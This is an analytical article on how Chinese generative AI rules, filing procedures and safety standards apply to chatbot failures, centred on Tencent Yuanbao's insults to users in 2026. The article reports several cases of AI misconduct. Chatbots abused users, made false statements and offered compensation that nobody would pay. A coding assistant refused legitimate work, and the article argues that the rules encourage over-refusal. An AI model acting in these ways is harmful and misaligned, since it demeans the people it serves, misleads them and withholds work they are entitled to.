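# How China's generative AI rules handle hostile and erratic chatbot behaviour, compared with the EU and the US

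## The Tencent Yuanbao incidents and the rules that might apply

China regulates public AI chatbots mainly through rules about content. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has required the companies that offer them to keep prohibited material, such as pornography and calls to overthrow the state, out of the chatbots' answers. In China, the European Union and the United States, it is harder to find the rule that applies when a chatbot goes wrong in other ways, such as abusing its user, losing track of a conversation, promising money that nobody will pay or refusing a simple task.

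Two examples from early 2026 involve Yuanbao, an AI assistant from the Chinese social media and gaming company Tencent. Tencent launched Yuanbao in May 2024 and later built it into WeChat, its messaging app. Yuanbao ranked third among Chinese consumer AI apps by weekly users in December 2025.

### Two insults in seven weeks

On Friday 2 January 2026, a user with the handle Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Jianghan had been using Yuanbao to fix code for an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks, according to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). Yuanbao called the request stupid, told the user to "get lost" and added, "If you want an emoji feature, go use a plugin yourself." In another reply, quoted in Li's *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (2026),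 it accused the user of wasting other people's time every day. Jianghan said the insults came twice within two hours, in answer to prompts with no prohibited or sensitive language, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report.

Tencent replied in the comments under the post the next day. It apologised for the "bad experience" and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". Some readers suspected that an irritated employee had typed the replies, but Tencent, citing its system logs, said that no human was involved and that the user's actions had not triggered the abuse. The company promised to investigate internally and make an "optimisation" to the model to avoid a repeat. By Monday morning the original post had disappeared, though copies kept circulating. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, mentioned screenshots from multiple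 users, whereas the other reports trace the episode to Jianghan alone.

A similar incident followed 45 days later, on 16 February, Chinese New Year's Eve, when a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive greeting image. He gave about five commands, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), and changed his request each time because the pictures disappointed him. He said he had used no banned words or suggestive phrases. The early images were poor but harmless. In the last one, an obscenity about the reader's mother replaced the greeting "Happy New Year, may your career be smooth". Tencent apologised again. TechNode reported that the company attributed the image to abnormal output during "multi-turn interactions", meaning conversations where each request builds on the ones before. Tencent said it had already taken steps to correct the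 problem.

Only Tencent could inspect the logs, and it has explained little. The phrase "low-probability anomaly" describes how rare such a reply is but doesn't explain its cause. The February explanation is a little more specific, and it would also fit the January incident, since Jianghan was revising code over several exchanges. It is unknown whether the January repair failed or the two outputs, one chat text and the other lettering inside a picture, had separate causes.

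### The regulator's public response

There is no known public regulatory action against Tencent over either insult. The closest is a national campaign against AI abuses that the CAC began in April 2026. The CAC named neither Tencent nor Yuanbao in its July notice on the first phase, carried in Xinhua's *Central Cyberspace Office Carries Out Phase One of the Campaign on AI Abuses* (2026). By then the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products.

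The CAC's September notice, carried by Xinhua as *Central Cyberspace Office Carries Out Phase Two of the Campaign on AI Abuses* (2026), lists Yuanbao with three other assistants whose operators had tightened checks on training data, restricted rule-breaking output and improved the labelling of AI-made content. It does not mention insults to users. A newspaper account of the notice, Yangchengpai's *Regulator Urges Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Other Models to Rectify* (2026), also reports that officials pressed the operators of Yuanbao and other models to check them for content harmful to minors. That claim needs caution because the text Xinhua carried has no such passage about Yuanbao.

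The example cases in the September notice give a better idea of the CAC's priorities. Six of the seven groups concern account holders who misused AI, for instance by posting fake disaster footage, impersonating celebrities or distorting classic novels. The seventh concerns AI products themselves, for pornography and other material harmful to minors in the profiles and dialogue of chatbot characters. The CAC's hotline for complaints about AI follows the same pattern. Beijing Daily's *CAC Reporting Centre Opens a Special Zone for AI Abuses* (2026) lists the 14 kinds of problem the hotline has accepted since June, and hostility towards a user is not among them. Someone in Jianghan's position would have to argue that the insult showed "insufficient" filtering by the platform, or that it counted as vulgar content.

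Officials may have acted even though public notices show no action. In Guangdong, where Tencent has its headquarters, the CAC's local office also corrects companies through summonses and one-to-one instructions, which may leave no public record.

Two international registers logged the insults. The AI Incident Database classifies the January episode, *Incident 1382*, as exposure to toxic content. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists both episodes, as *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* and *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation*. Software writes the monitor's summaries, and the OECD does not treat them as its official view. An entry in either register has no legal effect on Tencent.

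### Behavioural failure and its four forms

A behavioural failure is a hostile, erratic, false or useless output that fits no clearly prohibited content category. A chatbot that produces pornography has also malfunctioned, but this definition excludes it because Chinese regulators already have a category for that content. Jianghan's case clearly fits the definition. The New Year obscenity is a less clear case, because the CAC's campaign targets vulgar content.

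Yuanbao was hostile to the user in both incidents, and chatbots from outside China have done the same. Davalos and Bass (2024) reported a conversation in which Microsoft's Copilot produced the sentence "I don't care if you live or die."

A chatbot is erratic when its output strays from the request or its manner becomes unstable, though it may not attack anyone. Davalos and Bass recall the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023. It gave long, oddly personal replies and called itself "Sydney", an early code name for the product. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations for a time and making the chatbot refuse certain questions.

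False statements and promises are harder for a user to notice because the tone is normal. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave inaccurate information about one of the campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's own admissions page, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested a lawsuit. Liang then sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan, according to Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), a provincial legal newspaper.

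The last form is the useless answer, in which the system refuses or evades a legitimate request that it could have fulfilled. NDTV described a coding assistant that refused to write more code after about an hour's work and told its user to develop the logic instead.

One reply can take several of these forms at once. Yuanbao's advice to "go use a plugin" was both hostile and useless to someone who needed a bug fixed. Separating the forms still helps with the legal analysis, because an insult may affect personal dignity, a false promise may be a contract issue, and a useless answer may mean the user did not receive the service on offer.

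### Why a model can do this without provocation

A large language model, the kind of system behind Yuanbao, generates text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities come from training on a vast body of human writing, which includes quarrels, sarcasm and forum posts telling beginners to fix their own code. Developers then train the model further to give polite and accurate answers, which makes abusive replies rare but does not eliminate them. If one reply in ten million is abusive, a service that sends 50 million replies a day will send five abusive ones a day. The probabilities also depend on the text so far, so one rude word makes the next more likely, and a long run of corrections may resemble the point in human exchanges where somebody loses patience.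 False statements arise in the same way, because a likely continuation need not be true and the basic process has no step that checks it against the facts.

People outside Tencent can only guess which of these mechanisms produced the Yuanbao insults. Li cited an industry analyst who suspected contaminated training data and suggested that the model had picked up offensive language from programmers' notes. That would explain the January replies, which came in a coding session, better than it would explain the greeting card.

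### The CAC and the ranks of Chinese rules

The CAC is the authority most likely to deal with such a failure in China. It began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office and took charge of all online content in August 2014, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It is both a government agency and the executive arm of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* adds that its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department. This background helps explain why the CAC's AI rules often read like rules for publishers.

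But its powers reach well beyond censorship. In July 2021 it opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market, and suspended new user registrations during the review. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts the episode.

The legal force of a Chinese rule depends on who issued it. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council, China's central government, issues administrative regulations. Both are binding, and courts apply them directly. Ministries and bodies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which are also binding but more limited. Under the Legislation Law, a departmental rule cannot impose new duties on citizens or companies without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. Under the Administrative Penalty Law,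 the only penalties it can create are warnings, public criticism and capped fines. A court reviewing an official decision consults departmental rules but does not have to follow one that conflicts with higher law.

A departmental rule normally opens with a list of the laws it is based on. The CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which six other government bodies approved, are based on laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, none of which is a law about AI. *Quick Commentary* (Jia and Long, 2026), on the draft rules for human-like AI, observed that China's AI industry had grown fast while the country still had no dedicated AI statute, so regulators had to borrow from other laws. *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) counted seven instruments drawn from other laws in this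 way since 2022, one of them still a draft. Some are departmental rules and others are lower-ranking official documents.

Below these are texts that are not binding by themselves. Recommended national standards, marked GB/T, are voluntary. Practice guides are weaker still, since they are only advice from a standards committee. Either can matter a good deal once officials use it to assess companies, and a company that needs the CAC's acceptance before a launch has a strong reason to test its model as the standard describes.

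Titles are a poor guide to rank. The State Council and the CAC both issue "Measures", and only the State Council's are administrative regulations. The instruments that matter most for behavioural failures in China are these:

| Instrument | Rank | Binding? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | Law | Yes | Governs contracts, compensation for harm, and rights such as dignity and reputation |
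| Cybersecurity Law | Law | Yes | Sets security duties for network operators, with penalties that lower rules rely on |
| Consumer protection law | Law | Yes | Gives people who buy or use services for daily life rights against the business |
| Measures for Internet Information Services | Administrative regulation | Yes | Lists content that online services may not publish |
| 2023 Interim Measures | Departmental rule | Yes | Set the main duties for public generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023 |
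| 2026 Companion Measures | Departmental rule | Yes | Cover AI services built on sustained emotional interaction, in force since 15 July 2026 |
| Basic safety standard (GB/T 45654-2025) | Recommended standard | No | Supports the testing and filing of generative AI services |
| Emergency response guide (September 2025) | Practice guide | No | Helps companies classify and handle generative AI security incidents |

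Two filing procedures accompany these texts. A public-facing service goes through generative AI filing with the CAC before launch, and the CAC publishes a list of the services that have completed it. Algorithm filing is a separate procedure that enters the service's algorithm in a CAC registry.

The 2023 Interim Measures apply to providers, meaning organisations or people that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that other companies build on. They do not cover a laboratory that only uses its model internally. Tencent offers Yuanbao to anyone with the app, so the 2023 Interim Measures applied to it as a provider on both days. The 2026 Companion Measures were not yet in force, and they exclude ordinary work assistants in any case.

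## Deciding whether an insult or erratic answer breaks the 2023 rules

Five provisions of the 2023 Interim Measures could apply to Yuanbao's coding insult. Article 4(1) bans certain content, Article 4(4) protects other people's health and reputation, and Article 4(5) deals with accuracy and reliability. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, and Article 13 requires a safe, stable and sustained service. No known ruling applies any of them to a chatbot abusing its own user, so the answer depends on how one interprets the text.

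Some of these provisions require a result, so a single bad output is a breach however careful the provider was. Others require effort, so a provider that took effective precautions complies even if the model later produces a bad output. The difference matters for chatbots because training cannot rule out abusive replies, and no provider could be sure of complying with a flat ban on them. Article 3 commits the state to "tolerant and cautious" supervision of generative AI, which gives officials a reason to read a doubtful clause in the provider's favour.

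### Prohibited content

Article 4(1) first requires upholding the Core Socialist Values, an official list of twelve ideals that includes civility and friendliness. Yuanbao was neither civil nor friendly, but ideals this broad are a weak basis for finding a breach. The operative part of the clause is a list of banned content, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. China Law Translate's English version omits the verb before this list. Under the Chinese text, providers and users "must not generate" such content, which is a duty of result.

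The 2023 rules' list of prohibited content does not mention insults, but it ends with a ban on other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, which could cover them. One such regulation, the State Council's Measures for Internet Information Services, forbids online services from producing or publishing content that insults or slanders others. If "get lost" is an insult in that sense, Yuanbao generated prohibited content.

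However, the items that Article 4(1) names mostly threaten the state, public order or whole groups of people, and a contemptuous remark about someone's emoji code does not. A regulator could reasonably limit its closing words to similarly serious content. That seems the better reading for a mild insult, though it would be harder to defend if a chatbot produced a long stream of degrading abuse.

### Illegal and undesirable information

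Article 9 of the 2023 Interim Measures makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", a category the CAC created in its 2019 *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, in force since March 2020 (the "2020 Provisions"). The Interim Measures were the first Chinese rules to put AI providers in that category. As a result, Tencent would struggle to argue that the model, rather than the company, wrote the insult.

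The 2020 Provisions divide unwanted content into two classes:

- **Illegal information** (Article 6) has eleven categories, including threats to national security, pornography and rumours that disturb economic and social order. The tenth covers "insulting or slandering others" and infringing their reputation, privacy and other legitimate rights. Producers must not make any of it, which is a duty of result.
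- **Undesirable information** (Article 7) has nine categories, including misleading headlines, celebrity scandal, sexual innuendo, gore and vulgarity. Producers must "take measures to prevent and resist" it, which is a duty of effort.

The tenth category of illegal information sets no minimum severity, so on its face it covers Yuanbao's remarks. But if every rude word were an illegal insult, much ordinary argument on the Chinese internet would be illegal too. The insult might instead count as undesirable content. It could be labelled "vulgar", though that word suits the New Year obscenity much better than the January replies. Article 7 also lists content that causes physical or mental discomfort, but its examples are bloodiness, horror and cruelty. Its last category, anything with an adverse effect on the online environment, is so broad that it could be interpreted in almost any way.

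The class matters because Article 4(1) of the 2023 Interim Measures refers to content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations, and China Justice Observer, a legal database, lists the 2020 Provisions as a departmental rule, which is a different rank. Content that is merely vulgar under Article 7 of the 2020 Provisions therefore falls outside that part of Article 4(1). Insults are still covered because the State Council's regulation bans them separately. Article 14 of the Interim Measures also requires a provider to correct the model and report to the authorities only when it discovers illegal content.

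A "platform" under the 2020 Provisions has a wider duty to act on and report both illegal and undesirable information. The definition covers services that transmit content, and it is unclear whether a chatbot does so. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University's law school argue in *Generative AI's Challenges to Online Content Governance* that AI providers fit neither of the traditional categories, content service or technical service, and need one of their own. For example, Article 34 of the 2020 Provisions requires a platform to respond to a producer's illegal content with measures such as a warning or the closure of the producer's account, so if Tencent were both producer and platform, it would have to discipline itself.

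The standard under Article 9 therefore depends on how the insult is classified. The provider must prevent the insult if it is illegal information, but only has to make an effort to prevent it if it is merely undesirable.

### An insult that only its target sees

Only Jianghan saw the replies until he posted them, so such messages may not count as insulting "others".

Grammatically, if Tencent is the producer, its user counts as another person, because the Chinese word *taren* means people other than the one who acts. The text also does not clearly require an audience. The English translation defines a producer as someone who "produces, reproduces and releases" content, as if all three were necessary, but the Chinese original lists the verbs without an "and". Article 6 forbids producing illegal information as well as releasing it.

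Other Chinese rules on verbal abuse depend more on scale. Time Weekly's *Who Answers for Online Abuse?* (2026) cites a 2013 judicial interpretation under which online defamation is serious enough for criminal punishment once a post reaches 5,000 views or 500 reposts. It also describes a man who was fined and ordered to apologise publicly after sending almost a thousand abusive messages about a blogger in comment sections and fan groups over more than a month. The draft Anti-Cyberviolence Law, which the CAC released for comment in July 2026, covers insults only when they are part of concentrated or sustained activity.

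Jianghan's two insults fall far below those thresholds. However, the comparison is of limited use because the thresholds concern crimes and campaigns of abuse, and the draft is not yet law. The thresholds suggest what Chinese authorities take seriously, but they do not define "insulting others" in the 2020 Provisions.

The closest scholarship is *On Damages for Infringement by Generative AI Service Providers* (2025) by Xu Wei, a law professor in Shanghai. For Xu, damage to reputation means that the public thinks less of the victim. The chatbot's own "opinion" does not count, because a model does not understand its words and has no legal personality. Xu still regards chatbot output as a public setting, though less public than a website post, because anyone can open a conversation and might receive the same content.

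That reasoning works for a false statement about a named person, which a stranger could obtain by asking about them, but it does not work well for "get lost", which contained no information about Jianghan. He published the screenshots himself, under a handle, and they embarrassed Tencent more than him. He can soundly claim to be one of the "others", but the insult did little harm to his reputation. It would be easier to argue that the insult offended his dignity, which the Civil Code also protects and which does not depend on what third parties think.

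### Health, reputation and honour

Article 4(4) of the 2023 Interim Measures is the provision most relevant to hostile behaviour. Providers and users must respect the lawful rights and interests of others, must not endanger their "physical and psychological well-being", and must not infringe rights such as reputation and honour. The clause does not mention reasonable or effective measures, so trying to prevent these harms is not enough to comply.

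A user in Jianghan's position could argue that contempt from a tool he relied on was bad for his mental health, and that "endanger" requires only a risk of harm. The phrase "lawful rights and interests" is also broad enough to include dignity.

The counter-argument is that the clause is narrower than the translation suggests. The Chinese phrase, *shenxin jiankang*, is closer to "physical and mental health". Two rude replies might upset a healthy adult, but they would rarely put that person's mental health at risk. The reference to honour does not help show a breach either, because the right of honour in Chinese civil law protects titles and awards a person has received.

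Whether a reply breaches Article 4(4) could depend on the user. Copilot's "I don't care if you live or die" would be a much stronger case for a breach if the reader were suicidal, even though it is no more abusive than Yuanbao's replies. Article 4(4) therefore covers dangerous hostility better than ordinary rudeness.

### Reliability and stable service

Article 4(5) requires providers to use "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to increase transparency and to make generated content more accurate and reliable. An assistant that abuses a user during a debugging session is not reliable in the everyday sense. Tencent called the output "a low-probability anomaly", accepting that the service should not have produced it.

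The clause lists reliability next to accuracy, so "reliability" may mean only that users can trust the information. A rude answer can be accurate, and "go use a plugin yourself" might have been sound advice. Erratic output fits the clause more easily, because a reply that strays from the request is unreliable whether the term is read narrowly or broadly.

Even on the wide reading, an insult alone would not prove a breach, because Article 4(5) requires only effort. An official would need to know how Tencent tested the model, what filters it used and what it changed after the January complaint. The New Year insult is some evidence that the precautions were too weak, but not proof, because its cause is unknown. The transparency half of the clause also requires only effort, and it does not expressly require a provider to explain an individual failure.

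The CAC softened Article 4(5) before it took effect. The April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text requires effective measures instead. In *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*, Laney Zhang (2023) of the Law Library of Congress found a similar change for training data, where a duty to take effective measures to improve quality replaced broader language on responsibility for the sources. Cai Peng (2023), a lawyer at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, compared the two versions and called the final duties more restrained. This history makes it difficult to interpret Article 4(5) as guaranteeing good output.

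Article 13 is not softened in this way. Providers must supply "safe, stable, and sustained services" so that users can use them normally, which seems to require the result itself and not just an effort to achieve it. A user could argue that a coding assistant that insults him is unstable and that he could not use it normally. Tencent could reply that "stable" and "sustained" refer to keeping a service running, and that Yuanbao never went offline. Tencent's reading fits the context better, since the article doesn't mention the quality of individual answers. A prolonged erratic spell like Microsoft's "Sydney" episode would be a better test, and could plausibly count as an unstable service in China.

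Article 4(5) gives a regulator the most workable argument that the Yuanbao insult broke the rules, but only with evidence from inside Tencent. The provisions that need no such evidence require officials to stretch the meaning of a word such as "insult", "health" or "stable".

### False and useless answers

The same provisions apply differently when the chatbot is polite but wrong, or polite and no help.

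| Provision of the 2023 Interim Measures | Duty | False answer | Useless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4(1), prohibited content | Result | Applies if the falsehood is of a kind that the law bans | Does not apply to a simple refusal |
| Article 4(4), health and rights | Result | Applies if the answer harms someone's reputation or endangers health | Applies rarely, for instance if a refusal puts a person in danger |
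| Article 4(5), accuracy and reliability | Effort | Clearest fit | Arguable, since a refusal contains little content to be accurate |
| Article 9, producer's responsibility | Depends on the content | Applies to harmful rumours, not ordinary mistakes | Adds little |
| Article 13, stable service | Result | Weak fit | Best argument, if refusals prevent normal use |

Liang's university enquiry shows why the content ban does not cover an ordinary falsehood. Article 4(1) mentions "fake and harmful information" only as an example of content that the law already prohibits, and wrong details about a campus, given to one applicant, are not a rumour that disturbs public order. The chatbot also promised compensation, but the 2023 Interim Measures do not address whether anyone made a binding offer. That leaves Article 4(5), under which Liang would have to show poor precautions as well as a wrong answer.

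A false statement about a person is more serious because it can damage their reputation. Xu would consider how the technology works, how much users generally trust it and whether the interface warned them of errors. Because people increasingly believe chatbots, he proposes that courts treat the false statement as initial evidence of harm and require the provider to disprove that harm.

The difference between a duty of result and a duty of effort makes it safer for providers to train their models to decline when in doubt, which leaves some users with harmless requests without a useful answer. A provider that generates banned content breaches a firm prohibition, while one whose model refuses too much faces, at most, a debatable argument about reliability or normal use.

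### Why the rules centre on content

The official press briefing on the 2023 Interim Measures lists the dangers the authorities had in mind: false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems, and bias and discrimination. It does not mention chatbots that mistreat their users.

The CAC also had existing categories of forbidden content from its years of supervising news sites and social media, and Article 9 carried them over to AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has described the country's rule-making as iterative, with regulators introducing, updating and replacing measures as new problems arise. This method is quick, and the 2023 Interim Measures went from public draft to final text in about three months. It also means new rules tend to reuse the categories of earlier ones, including their gaps.

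Yang and colleagues similarly sort the risks of AI output into personal, harmful and wrong information. Their examples of harmful information are hate speech, fraud and infringing content. That category could be stretched to include an insult to the user, but they do not discuss this. Content categories can be broad enough to include some abuse, though. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introducing its translation of the draft basic safety standard, listed bullying and defamation among the content the draft was meant to prevent, alongside pornography and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

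China's 2023 rules arguably regulate more than content. Article 4(4) covers effects on people, Article 4(5) the quality of answers, and Article 13 the service as a whole. None of them depends on a banned topic, so a regulator could cite all three against a hostile or erratic chatbot without waiting for a new law.

The reply is right about the text, but these clauses do not define a serious malfunction, set a tolerable rate of abusive replies, or tell a provider what to do after finding a rude answer. For illegal content, by contrast, Article 14 applies directly. Later rule-making points to the same weakness. In *The Regulatory Thread of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction*, Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Han Kun observe that Chinese regulators have begun to look beyond content to the effects of human-like AI on psychology, behaviour and relationships. The CAC and its partner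 agencies did so through new rules for particular products. They evidently found Article 4(4)'s general wording insufficient, though they may simply have wanted more detail.

Xu argues that public enforcement through administrative liability has to supplement private claims. He describes AI infringement as large in scale but tiny in each instance, so most victims have little to gain from suing and damages do not deter the provider. He is writing about personality rights and intellectual property, but his reasoning also fits chatbot insults well, since hardly anyone would sue over being called stupid.

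### What scholars' draft AI laws would add

China's State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and groups of scholars have written their own drafts, which have no legal force. The best known is the Model AI Law. An early version came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in August 2023, and *The Normative Sources of Generative AI Users' Duty of Care* (Liu and Ma, 2025) cites version 3.0.

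The drafts' main addition on liability concerns who must prove fault. Under an ordinary fault rule, the victim must show that the provider was careless. According to Xu, Article 70 of version 2.0 of the Model AI Law would presume fault, so the provider would have to show that it took proper care. Article 85 of a separate scholars' draft would presume fault only for "critical" AI and keep the ordinary rule for other systems. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, argues for a similar split under existing law. He would presume fault when the defendant is liable as a handler of personal information, and otherwise require the victim to prove it.

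A presumption of fault would help someone like Jianghan, who cannot see the logs or the test results. More specifically, Yang and colleagues propose that providers keep generation logs, prompts and outputs as evidence for later disputes, and that a court could presume fault if a provider refused to hand over the necessary information. Tencent could then no longer rely on a phrase such as "low-probability anomaly" while withholding its records.

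Even if the burden of proof changed, Jianghan would still have to show that the replies violated a right and caused harm that the law recognises, and two insults in a coding session might not be enough.

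## Testing and filing a service before launch

To show that Tencent was careless, a user or an official would need to know how the company had tested Yuanbao. Some of that evidence should exist before any dispute, because China requires providers of influential public chatbots to assess them and file them with the authorities. Since March 2026, some developers have also had to put their projects through an ethics review.

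### Four procedures around Article 17

Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and complete algorithm filing. The measures do not define the phrase, but a general assistant that anyone can question about any subject is hard to exclude. The April 2023 draft was broader. It required providers to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering any generative AI service to the public, as Zhang noted for the Library of Congress.

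Article 17 does not mention generative AI filing by name. The CAC runs that procedure under the Interim Measures and has added a lighter one, registration, for products built on a model that has already completed filing. Providers therefore face four procedures, which overlap:

| Procedure | Who must do it | What they submit | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people | A report, which goes in with the generative AI filing | Nothing beyond the filing entry |
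| Generative AI filing | The same providers, for their own models | Filing form, assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, test accounts | An entry in the CAC's list and a filing number |
| Registration | Providers of such services that directly call a filed model | Similar papers, without the assessment report | An entry in an official list and a launch number |
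| Algorithm filing | The same kinds of provider, and companies that supply them with the technology | A signed commitment, an account of safety responsibilities, a self-assessment, a text for publication | A filing number and a summary of how the algorithm works and what it is for |

The city government of Guangzhou describes how a company files a new model in its *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration*. The company gets a form from the CAC's provincial office, assesses its own model and submits the papers. Provincial officials read them and run their own safety tests. If the model falls short, the company changes it and tries again. The national CAC then reviews the papers and the technology again before issuing a filing number. If it rejects the filing, the company has to start over.

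The company must supply two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation rules and one without, so officials can examine both the model's raw output and what an ordinary user would see.

Registration is simpler because the underlying model has already been through filing. That reasoning works well for prohibited content but less well for behaviour, because an app developer can give a filed model a persona or standing instructions that can change how it treats users. The developer still submits test questions and keywords, but no assessment report on the finished product.

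Algorithm filing, by contrast, can come after the launch, because a provider has ten working days from the start of the service to complete it. It also covers more of the supply chain. Han Kun (2023) explained that under China's 2023 rules on deep synthesis, its term for AI-generated media, both the company that offers a service and the company that supplies the underlying model or algorithm must file.

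### The public registers and later failures

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filing for 1,245 generative AI services and registration for another 955 applications or functions, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). In those two months the CAC added 133 filings, including three for AI that runs on phones and one for a human-like companion service, while local offices added 224 registrations. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 filings and 435 registrations. Registrations have more than doubled in the ten months since, and a growing share of Chinese AI products have come to market through registration, the lighter procedure.

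A product already on the market must show the name of the filed model it uses and the filing or launch number, either in a prominent place or on its details page. This lets users see which company's model an unfamiliar app uses. That helps with a complaint, since the company that built the app may not know why the model misbehaved.

The published entries have no place for complaints, faults or corrections after launch. The CAC's list identifies services that have completed the procedure, and the algorithm registry describes an algorithm's principles, operation, uses and purpose. The CAC may keep records of failures internally, but someone checking Yuanbao's entry before relying on the chatbot would not learn about the insults.

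The registry has critics even as a description of algorithms. Liu Tianlong (2025), a law student in Chongqing, argued in *The Filing Duty of Algorithm Recommendation Providers* that the rules do not make clear the legal nature of the filing or what it must contain. He also criticised the lack of a proper mechanism for publishing the information.

A failure does not by itself require the provider to update its filing, either. Article 17 requires providers to amend or cancel an algorithm filing, most naturally when the filed information changes, such as when they add a function or end the service. In November 2026, for example, Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by the business outlet Yicai (2026). A rude reply does not change the filed information. If the provider retrains the model in response, it may need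 to do a new in-house assessment. The basic safety standard calls for one after an "important" update, but it does not define "important" or tell the provider to send the result to the CAC.

The CAC rarely publishes changes to existing filings. It reported one for September and October, in a list of more than a thousand services. Chinese companies release new model versions much more often, so many updates probably don't change the public entry, although some may appear as new filings.

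### The standard behind the assessment

The State Administration for Market Regulation and China's standards agency issued the basic safety standard on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November, two months before Yuanbao's first insult. The standard's English title translates *anquan* as "safety", but the word also means "security", so the security assessment in Article 17 and the safety assessment in the standard concern the same thing.

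The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document, which AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Providers were to assess themselves by the document's methods and submit the report when filing. Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, pointed out in *Clarifying the Logic of Algorithm Safety Assessment* that the document's effect depended on how regulators, companies and outside testers used it. The same is true of the standard. Georgetown's translators add that fierce competition and the rapid turnover of models make it unclear how far officials can enforce its stricter parts.

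Appendix A lists 31 safety risks in five groups. Appendix B sets out how a provider might test for them, with a bank of at least 2,000 questions that the provider updates every month.

| Group in Appendix A | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, violence, obscenity, false and harmful information | 50 |
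| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation | 50 |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy | 20 |
| A.5 Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content that cannot help the user | 20 |

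A hostile chatbot fits best under A.4(a), which covers endangering another person's physical or mental health. The wording follows Article 4(4) of the Interim Measures and is just as hard to apply to ordinary rudeness. An assessor could also try A.4(g), a catch-all for other legitimate rights and interests, which might include dignity. Insults and rudeness are not on the list.

A provider can satisfy the standard for A.4(a) with only 20 questions on health out of 2,000, or 1% of the bank. The required minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider has considerable freedom over the other 870 and could add hundreds on hostility.

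The content of the test questions also matters. The standard describes a related bank, used to improve the model during training, as a set of questions that can make the model produce risky output. A test question for A.4(a) might therefore ask for a dangerous diet or for encouragement to self-harm. Jianghan, however, asked for help with an emoji feature. Anyone building a bank around the 31 risks would have no obvious reason to include an ordinary coding request like this, because nobody would expect it to provoke risky output.

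Keyword filters leave a similar gap. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, but those keywords need only cover the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2. A filter built to that minimum might have caught the New Year obscenity if it could read text inside a picture, but it would probably have missed "Get lost".

The rules on training data do not clearly cover the problem either. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", which here mainly means the 29 risks in A.1 to A.4. Even if the industry analyst Li cited was right that Yuanbao picked up its abuse from programmers' notes, a forum full of curt advice to beginners could stay within the 5% limit, because curtness is not one of the 29 risks.

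### Accuracy, usefulness and refusals

Appendix A of the standard lists false and useless answers as safety risks, under A.5. The first item is inaccurate content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge or mainstream understanding. The second is content that contains no gross error but "cannot help the user".

A.5 applies only to service types with higher safety requirements, such as critical infrastructure, automatic control, medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. The words "such as" leave the list open, so an official could perhaps add a service that helps pupils choose a university. A general chatbot does not fall under A.5 merely because a user asks it about a campus, as Liang did. Yet every provider's question bank must cover all 31 risks, including those in A.5, even though a wrong answer from a general chatbot may not count as an A.5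 risk.

Section 5.2 separately sets general duties of accuracy and reliability for every provider. For accuracy, providers must use technical measures to make answers fit the user's intent better, agree better with common knowledge and contain fewer errors. For reliability, they must improve the format of answers and raise the share of valid content, so that the answers help users more. Section 5.2 sets no error rate for either duty. In the recommended assessment, the examiner checks that the provider's documents include requirements and technical measures for accuracy and reliability, but does not measure how often the answers are wrong.

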